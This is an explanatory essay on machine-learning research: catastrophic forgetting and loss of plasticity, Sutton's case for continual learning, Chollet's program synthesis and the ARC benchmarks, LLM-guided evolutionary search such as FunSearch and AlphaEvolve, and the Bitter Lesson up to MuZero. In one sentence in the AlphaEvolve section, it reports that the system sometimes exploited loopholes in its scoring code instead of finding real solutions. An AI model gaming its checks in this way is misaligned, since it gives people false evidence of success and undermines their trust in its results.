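Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks share weights. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 1. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 3.

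| Training | w₁ and w₂ | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B | 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B mixed together | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A, then B with steps 100 times smaller for w₁ | 1.02 and 1.98 | 1.02 | 3 |

When the network trains on B after A, the loss has the same slope for both weights, so both rise by 1. The loss for B doesn't include task A, so doing worse on A doesn't raise it. Real networks tend to forget quickly and drastically, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, although people learn one thing after another without much trouble.

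One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new data, as in the third row. Another is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, much like the fourth row. Forgetting can also be less complete than it looks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites findings that a network's earlier layers often preserve what it learned, so retraining the output layer restores the old skill fairly easily.

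Preventing forgetting doesn't guarantee that a network can keep learning. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that networks trained with elastic weight consolidation still became much worse at learning new tasks.

### Two thousand image tasks

Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. The main experiment on it comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The team randomly paired 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to make tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, seeing each one 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. It kept its weights from one task to the next, except for those leading into its two output units, which the team reset. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score, and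 later pairs were no harder than earlier ones.

Accuracy typically rose at first and then fell a long way. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports 89% accuracy on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th. By then the deep network was only about as accurate as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, so the deep network's five hidden layers were contributing almost nothing. The linear network can't lose plasticity in this experiment because the resets wipe all its weights before each task.

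In one test, a network learned 100 classes of images, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the end. A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Its own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from, even though its surroundings stayed the same.

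Dohare and colleagues found that many units in these networks had stopped responding. Suppose a unit outputs [x − 2], where the brackets again turn negative numbers into 0, and x is always between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, so the slope for the unit's weights is 0 too. Gradient descent can't revive such a unit unless earlier layers change x. Up to 90% of a network's units may die over a long sequence of tasks, according to Amii, a Canadian AI institute where some of the researchers work.

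The weights had also grown. In a network that rescales its activations, as most modern ones do, multiplying a layer's weights by ten may leave its output unchanged, but a step of the same length then has much less effect. *SingularClip* (2026) describes this as a falling effective step size that can eventually stall learning. The remaining units had also become more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct features. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails, most of the useful curvature has already disappeared from its loss on the new task, so gradient descent can make little progress.

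### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the least useful hidden units with random new ones. After each ordinary gradient step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a score for each unit: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge. On the ImageNet tasks, these were units less than about 100 steps old.
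3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a running count. When the count passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest score and takes 1 off the count.
4. It gives that unit random incoming weights, like those at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to 0.

For example, a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 to its score calculation. A dead unit contributes 0, so its score shrinks by 1% per step and is less than a hundredth of its old value after 500 steps. In the 100-class test, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the algorithm replaced one in 100,000 per step, or about one unit every 200 steps.

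Because the outgoing weights start at 0, a new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. If its output is useful, gradient descent strengthens its outgoing weights. If not, its score stays low and it will probably be replaced in turn. The new random weights don't depend on the current error, so they are blind variation in Campbell's sense, and selection is based on the scores. This is close to the combination of evolution and gradient descent that Togelius had asked for.

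Continual backpropagation outperformed every other method the researchers tried on the ImageNet tasks, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class test. In the simulated ant task, it also needed a small penalty on large weights, because without one the results depended heavily on the settings.

### Does the remedy have to be random?

Dohare and colleagues concluded that "methods based on gradient descent are not enough" and that a network needs a random component to keep learning. They argued that random starting weights give a network variety, but that training uses it up. Dead units are the best example, since the gradient can't reactivate them.

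Their own results only partly support this. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so gradient descent shrinks every weight a little at each step. This adds no new randomness, yet the network kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. L2 regularisation worked less well in other experiments, where the ant's weights became so small that it couldn't commit to good behaviour, and the network in the 100-class test lost plasticity despite the penalty.

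Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, argue that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place. They combined weight decay, which shrinks the weights, with layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they average 0 and have a variance of 1. The combination almost eliminated plasticity loss on a range of artificial tasks, without random replacement of units. However, *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) notes that weight decay needs careful tuning because it pushes weights towards zero instead of a suitable size. In reinforcement learning, *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that layer normalisation fixed performance in training but not reliably in new situations,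 unless the researchers also either pulled the weights back towards their starting values or shrank them and added noise.

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, November 2026) directly compared networks trained on 500 ImageNet pairs. An unmodified network's accuracy while learning fell from 81.8% to 54.9%, barely better than guessing, and 90% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead. Smaller steps prevented the decline, but average accuracy was then only 75.0%.

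Their own remedy keeps units from drifting into the range where they output nothing. It subtracts the average from each layer's inputs and limits the constants that units add. It prevented the loss of plasticity on the ImageNet pairs, where it did better than continual backpropagation and about as well as L2. Both L2 and continual backpropagation did better than it on another benchmark, which shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits.

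To test the cause more directly, Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced only the slopes of a worn-out network's units (the factors that backpropagation multiplies by) with those from early in training. Accuracy on the next task rose by 15.7 points. In a separate experiment with random labels, limiting the constants after the damage brought only a small, uncertain improvement. So a method without random replacement can prevent the damage, but replacement may still be better at repairing it.

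Experiments that change tasks abruptly may also overstate how serious the problem is in practice. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, then gave the same digits new labels. With sudden changes, accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When they moved from each set of labels to the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Lyle and colleagues had similarly found that changing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, while changing 10% at a time caused a rapid decline. But some real changes are abrupt, such as when someone moves a robot to a new building. And the ant lost its ability to walk even though nothing around it had changed.

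Dohare and colleagues showed that a network trained with plain gradient descent can gradually lose its ability to learn. They also claimed that any remedy must involve randomness, but this is too strong, because changes to the loss or the architecture often work about as well as methods that use it.

### Sutton's case for lifelong learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, thinks all real learning is continual. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They explain why in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

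Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is dealing with. When that changes, the agent has to learn again. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

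Sutton doesn't think in-context learning fills this gap. He says language models got their concepts from learning in the weights, and he wants that learning to continue after training. He and Javed also reject synthetic data as a substitute for experience, because people have to decide what data to generate and any simulation is much simpler than the world.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a cure with two parts. First, each weight gets its own step size, which the system also learns, so that new examples barely change the weights that old knowledge depends on. The fourth row of the earlier table shows the effect. Second, the system introduces random new units, as in continual backpropagation. Javed says that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so for large models the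 cure is still only a proposal.

The big world argument convincingly explains why any fixed model will sometimes be wrong or out of date. It makes a weaker case that the model's weights must change during use, because there are other ways to give a model new information.

### Notes, retrieval and retraining

A model can write notes about what it has learned and read them later, or search a collection of documents for what it needs. Developers can also train a model to answer without its notes as it would with them, which moves the knowledge into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that a combination of these methods may be enough, and that cost and technical difficulty may be the main obstacles.

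Notes have limits, though. A model that wrote 2,000 tokens of notes a day would have 730,000 after a year, so it would need good ways to select or compress them. The essay also accepts that there is no general recipe for transferring what a model learns in one context to others. According to the essay, models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier, as when a mathematician moves into a new field. But it points out that a model can reach new results without learning as efficiently as a person.

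Periodic retraining is the more established substitute. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues described the usual practice as discarding the old network and training a new one on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Developers sometimes train an existing model further instead, as they did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its autocomplete model with data from many users. Javed considers Cursor's method real but inefficient continual learning, because anyone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

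In-context learning could also help with learning in the weights instead of replacing it. In her 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that a model can make more targeted changes to its weights if it can recognise which task it is doing. She also warns that many ways of evaluating and aligning models assume the model stays fixed. That is a reason to prefer occasional retraining even if continual learning works.

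### Measurements on language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) made the best measurements of plasticity in language models, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

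Learning other languages first helped most of the models with Vietnamese. Later it began to hurt, and every model eventually got worse, though the changes were small. The largest model's score improved by little more than 1.5% before its decline began. The decline started later in larger models, roughly according to the formula

number of 5-billion-token tasks before decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

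so doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits an earlier study by Jacob Springer and colleagues, who found that models of about this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

If the formula held for the K2-Horizon flagship, decline would begin after about 240 trillion tokens, far more than the roughly 17 trillion in its first two stages of training. This estimate extrapolates from models a thousand times smaller, so it is only rough evidence that the largest models may avoid the decline at current training lengths.

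The three smallest models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together throughout, so the loss doesn't require sudden changes of task. All the models had layer normalisation and an ordinary amount of weight decay, so this combination doesn't completely prevent the loss. Neither dead units nor growing weights consistently accompanied the decline. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but the model with the worst decline showed no rise in inactive units while it was getting worse.

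Forgetting also seems manageable over a few tasks, since reinforcement learning did not harm general knowledge in Hoy and colleagues' four-task experiment. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that language models are trained in stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. It attributes the models' retention mainly to their size and pretraining, both of which reduce forgetting.

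None of this tests the kind of learning Sutton wants. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, each update averaged over about half a million tokens, and training stayed on each language for billions of tokens. An agent that learns from its own experience gets a single stream of events, often with only one chance to learn from each. Javed says that simply updating a whole model on one example at a time quickly destroys what it has learned.

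## Searching for programs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, thinks gradient descent fits smooth functions well but often fails to find exact algorithms, even ones only a few lines long. Updating the weights more often would not fix this problem. He wants machines to search for short programs, with neural networks guiding the search.

### Almost right at addition

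Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained network as a chain of simple, continuous transformations. That suits perception, because a small change to a photograph of a cat should hardly change the network's output, but in arithmetic, changing one digit can change every digit of the answer. Chollet argues that for most tasks, no network of reasonable size will work, or if one exists, training may not find it. His example is a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written out in digits. It becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it never learns the exact procedure for carrying.

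For example, suppose a network decides whether to carry 1 into a column by looking only at the three columns to its right, and doesn't carry if each of them adds up to 9. For 25,738 + 14,265 it gives 30,003 instead of 40,003, because the carry from the last column has to pass through three columns that each add up to 9. On random five-digit numbers, this shortcut gets about one sum in 1,100 wrong, so the mistakes barely affect the loss. On random 1,000-digit numbers, it gets more than a third of the sums wrong. The schoolbook method, which fits in a few lines of code, works for numbers of any length.

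The weakness may not be as deep as Chollet suggests. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, marking each digit's place in its number, and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Gradient descent came much closer to the real addition algorithm once people had supplied information about which digits line up. This help is like supplying the form of a physical law, and the result still isn't exact.

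Chollet also objects to what a network does after training. He compares its weights to a database of small programs, and a prompt to a query that fetches one. In his view, a language model can blend stored programs but can't assemble a new one for an unfamiliar situation. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on numbers is a counterexample to a strict version of this claim. It fitted rules it had never seen, although they were all weighted sums.

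### Too many programs to try

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits some examples or meets a specification. In the simplest version, people choose a set of basic operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "recolour the largest shape". The computer then tries combinations until one turns every example input into the right output. Three or four examples can be enough, because few short programs fit all of them by luck.

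But the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 operations, there are 50ⁿ programs of n steps. A computer that tests a million programs a second takes about 6 seconds to test every four-step program, about 4 hours for six steps, and more than a year for eight.

Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, propose using a neural network's intuition to narrow the search for programs. They distinguish two ways of recognising similarity. People recognise a face because it is close enough to one they remember, whereas a programmer merges two functions because their structures match exactly. Neural networks are good at judging closeness, and program search can handle exact structure.

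If a network could narrow each step to five likely operations, the search would have only 390,625 eight-step programs to check, which would take less than half a second. But the network has to be very reliable. If its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time at each step, the search can find the right eight-step program only 43% of the time.

Researchers had built such hybrids before language models became good at coding. Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* added a learned model to a symbolic search, partly because purely neural systems needed a lot of data and could not guarantee that their programs were correct. In SketchAdapt, a system from MIT, a network drafts the program, leaving blanks where its confidence is low, and a search fills them in.

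### The ARC tests

In 2019 Chollet published ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure how well a system copes with tasks it hasn't met before. Each task has its own rule and shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Willison (2024) describes a task in which the solver must draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the tasks need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, with no language or facts about the world.

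In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the winner scored 19% by brute-force program search, while GPT-3 scored 0%. By 2025 developers had scaled up language models about 50,000-fold, but models that answered without extended reasoning still scored only about 10%, whereas Chollet expects his readers to score above 95%. Competitors did better than those models. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.

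Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. According to Chollet's textbook, the lower score cost about $200 per task and the higher one over $20,000.

The second version of the test, from March 2025, was harder to solve by brute force. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the competitions, had confirmed that at least two people could solve each task. Yet o3 scored only 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed the 85% target, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

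The third version consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions and must discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. To get 100%, an AI has to finish every level with no more actions than the median person who completed it. When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

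That lead lasted about six months. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in total. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game, before bonuses. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning retained, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%.

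### Gradient descent and search in the leading entries

These systems mixed training and search in very different proportions. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task and tested them on the task's examples. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the test this way would take over 100 million programs per task. Vakde used no program search in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. His small transformer started from random weights and trained during the test on the practice puzzles and the visible parts of the test puzzles.

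*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It uses evolution to search for the program that best compresses the examples, and costs $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the competition's public leaderboard.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses an open language model as a coding agent. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can read later.

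| Entry | Score | Gradient training beforehand | Weight updates during the test | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | 19%, version 1 | No | No | Brute force over programs |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 43%, version 1 | Yes | No | Thousands of programs per task |
| o3, 2024 | 87.5%, version 1 | Yes | No | Long written reasoning |
| Vakde | 44%, version 1, public tasks | No | Yes | None |
| NVARC, 2025 | 24%, version 2 | Yes | Yes | No program search |
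| AlexNot, 2026 | 13.3%, version 2, public tasks | No | No | Evolution of programs |
| Frieder, 2026 | 75.6%, version 3, public leaderboard | Yes | No | Agents write and test scripts |

The scores come from different sets of tasks and very different budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. AlexNot shows that search without gradient descent can solve some of these tasks extremely cheaply. But the systems with the highest scores all used a large network trained by gradient descent, and most could solve new tasks without changing the network's weights.

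### Chollet's predictions

Chollet expected program synthesis to win the 2020 competition, and it did. His later predictions were less accurate. In October 2024 he said that an inability to adapt to even slight novelty was an intrinsic limitation "of all deep learning". On the same occasion Knoop said that neither o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, nor any other existing frontier approach could beat ARC. Two months later o1's successor, o3, scored 87.5%. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

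He now counts o3's written reasoning as a form of test-time adaptation, along with program search and weight updates during the test, and says that earlier networks lacked this ability. The 10% score shows he was right that making models bigger was not enough. But o3 learned to reason through gradient descent, so its success is hard to reconcile with a limit on all of deep learning. His claim now applies mostly to networks that answer without reasoning first.

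When Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to learn a new game. In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, writing a sequence of moves as, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This is the kind of exact, symbolic model that Chollet thought would require program search, and a network wrote it without being given a language for it.

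However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it isn't clear from the scores how much Astra's training had prepared it for games like these. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. According to Faisal, it plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones.

### Symbolic descent

Chollet and Mike Knoop announced their laboratory, Ndea, in January 2025. Its launch statement calls program synthesis and deep learning "equally important" and describes using neural networks to guide the search for programs. By April 2026 its aim sounded more radical. Ndea quoted Chollet as saying it was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using what he calls symbolic descent.

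Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the interview, describes how symbolic descent would look for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, because shorter explanations are more likely to hold for new cases. Gradient descent instead adjusts the numbers in a large, fixed formula. For the four force measurements used earlier, the fitted formula F = 1.5m + 1.5a − 2.25 is long and slightly wrong each time, while F = ma is short and exactly right.

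Chollet expects such models to need far less data than neural networks. Ndea does not explain in its statements how symbolic descent gets from a worse formula to a better one. This is the hard part, because formulas have no slope to follow. According to the summary, Chollet puts the chance of success at around 10% to 15%. The laboratory has not given up on neural networks, and in February 2026 it was advertising for someone with deep learning expertise to help guide its search.

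### Language models that rewrite programs

Language models are trained on a great deal of code, so the changes they propose to a program usually make sense, unlike the random changes that Brette describes. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to generate variations in evolutionary searches, while an ordinary program scores the results.

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known early system, FunSearch, in December 2023. They applied it to the cap set problem, which concerns points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest set of points that contains no line.

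People wrote most of the program. It goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. In three dimensions there are 27 points and the largest possible set has 9, so the loop might go like this (the proposal is made up):

1. The starting function gives every point (x, y, z) a priority of 0. The program takes the points in numerical order and ends up with a set of 8.
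2. The language model receives some of the best functions so far and the request to write a better one.
3. It proposes a priority of 1 if z equals the remainder when x² + y² is divided by 3, and 0 otherwise.
4. The scoring program runs the new function, gets a set of 9 and checks that it contains no line.
5. The function goes into the database with its score, so it is likely to appear in later prompts. Functions that crash or produce invalid sets drop out.

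In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the same starting function gives a set of 256. FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than the previous record of 496. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The variation is much less blind than random mutation, but selection works as it does in ordinary evolution.

FunSearch could need millions of proposals. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues presented in May 2025, used stronger models, worked on whole programs and could succeed with thousands. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method until then, which Volker Strassen published in 1969.

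To get this result, people gave AlphaEvolve a standard gradient descent program that searches for multiplication schemes by reducing an error step by step, and the language models rewrote parts of its code. So gradient descent trained the models and did the numerical work, while selection determined which versions of the code were kept. Togelius had wanted this kind of combination.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Results got worse when the models always started from the original program instead of building on improved versions, and when a small language model made all the proposals.

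However, the scoring program has to be correct. When Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in late 2025, it sometimes found loopholes in the scoring code instead of real solutions.

Others have applied the same approach to the ARC tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two evolutionary entries from September 2025. Jeremy Berman evolved instructions in plain English and scored 29.4% on the second version of the tests for $3,648. Eric Pang evolved Python programs and saved the useful ones in a library, much as Chollet recommends, and scored 26.0% for $476.

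In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write programs that describe the rules of whole games. Their system, Schema, tests each program's predictions against the recorded moves, has the language model revise the program where the predictions fail, and then uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test with the same weights. The gap overstates what the method adds, because the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result, but reruns alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

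### Training the model during the search

A search also produces data that could improve the model that proposes programs. SOAR, which won second place among the papers in the 2025 competition, according to ARC Prize, alternates between searching for programs and training the language model on the results. Even failed programs are useful, because a program that produces the wrong grids for one task correctly solves another task whose answers are those grids. With this extra training, several models together solved 52% of the public test tasks in the first version of ARC.

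In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues went further in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which trains a model on the single problem it is meant to solve. In each of 50 rounds, their system picks promising earlier solutions, and the model writes 512 new attempts that build on them. A program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning then updates the model's weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore replaced the plain average with an average of e^(β × score), which gives much more weight to the best scores. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, and a risky one scores 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The safe approach has the higher plain average, 1 to 0.5, but with β = 1 the risky one is ahead on the new average, 15.7 to 2.7.

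A newer method that uses gradient updates has been compared with AlphaEvolve on a problem by Paul Erdős. The problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other comes up too often. Mathematicians make progress on it by lowering the upper bound on a constant. The best human bound was 0.380927, AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924, and the newer method reached 0.380876. That is a much larger improvement than AlphaEvolve's, but it can't be attributed to the gradient updates alone, because the two systems used different language models and different amounts of computing.

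A test on a single programming task better separates the effects of the two ingredients. The task was to make a calculation used in predicting protein structures run as fast as possible on a graphics chip. The table gives the approximate running time, in milliseconds, of the best program from each version of the method. All versions used the same language model.

| | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
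|---|---|---|
| Each attempt starts afresh | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Attempts build on earlier solutions | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The best human program took about 1.4 milliseconds. Building on earlier solutions made by far the biggest difference. Gradient updates achieved almost nothing without it, but with it they cut the time by about another 40%, enough to beat the best human program. On this task, selection and gradient descent worked better together than either did alone.

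The full method cost a few hundred dollars per problem and set new records on most of the problems Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried. So far it works only where the score varies continuously. If every wrong answer scored the same, as with parity, the system would have no better solutions to build on and no high-scoring attempts to learn from.

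## The case for learning from data, and the case for built-in structure

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

General methods that can use more computing overtake specialised ones as computing gets much cheaper, which takes slightly longer than a typical research project. During the project itself the price hardly changes, so building in what experts know looks like the best way to improve a system. Sutton thinks chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed this pattern. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that relied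 on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

If expert knowledge is worth as much as a hundredfold increase in computing, and the price of computing halves every two years, the general method catches up in about 13 years.

Sutton wants researchers to build in methods of discovery but leave out the discoveries themselves, such as ideas about space, objects or symmetry. This is not a blank slate, and he notes without complaint that modern vision networks build in convolution, which makes a network treat every part of an image alike.

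The essay's argument also covers methods other than gradient descent. Sutton's first example, the chess computer Deep Blue, relied little on learning, and evolution and program search would also fit the argument if they kept improving with more computing. Blind search improves very slowly, though. Searching over programs made from 50 operations takes 50 times as much computing for each step added to the program, which means waiting about 11 years per step at the same rate of progress.

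### From Deep Blue to MuZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second and judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the example of a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue gave such a rook about half the credit it would get on an open file, and this rule was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen therefore describes Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, but IBM then improved both the chips and the features, so we can't tell from the two matches which mattered more.

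A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written good rules for judging a position. DeepMind solved this with neural networks, then built versions that relied on less and less human knowledge.

| Program | Search | Game knowledge that people supplied | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Alpha-beta, on special chips | Rules, opening moves, about 8,000 features | Very little |
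| AlphaGo, 2016 | Monte Carlo tree search | Rules, human games, handcrafted features, symmetries | Promising moves and likely winners |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Monte Carlo tree search | Rules, shape of the board, symmetries | The same, without human games |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Monte Carlo tree search | Rules, shape of the board, typical game length and number of legal moves | The same, in three games |
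| MuZero, 2019 | Monte Carlo tree search | Shape of the board, legal moves in the current position | The same, plus how moves change the game |

The first AlphaGo learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that its network predicted 57.0% of the human moves with all its input features and 55.7% with only the board and recent moves. So the network had learned most of what the other features provided, although even small gains in prediction made AlphaGo noticeably stronger.

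AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and had no human games to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle in which search improves the network and the network improves search. For each position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead, spending most of its effort on moves that the network favours or that lead to good positions. The network learns to match the search's choices, π, and the final result of the game, z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

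(z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. The search looks further ahead, finds that B leads to better positions, and tries B in 600 of its 800 simulations. The targets are then 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. The second part of the loss starts at 1.26 and falls to 0.56 if the network learns to match these targets. The next search then starts from better probabilities and can improve on them again.

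The closest thing to a controlled test was a match in which AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same type of network, training algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but it also had handcrafted features and began its training on human games. In another comparison, a network trained on expert moves predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

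AlphaGo Zero still needed search when it played. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

AlphaZero used the same approach for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with separate training for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program with extensive built-in expert knowledge. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but it had trained by playing 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 specialised chips. Critics thought the match conditions were unfair to Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under better conditions. The textbook *Learning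 to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

Stockfish's later history fits both sides of the debate. In 2020 its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and by 2024 they had removed the handwritten evaluation. But they kept a search heavily engineered for chess, and Stockfish has remained one of the strongest programs.

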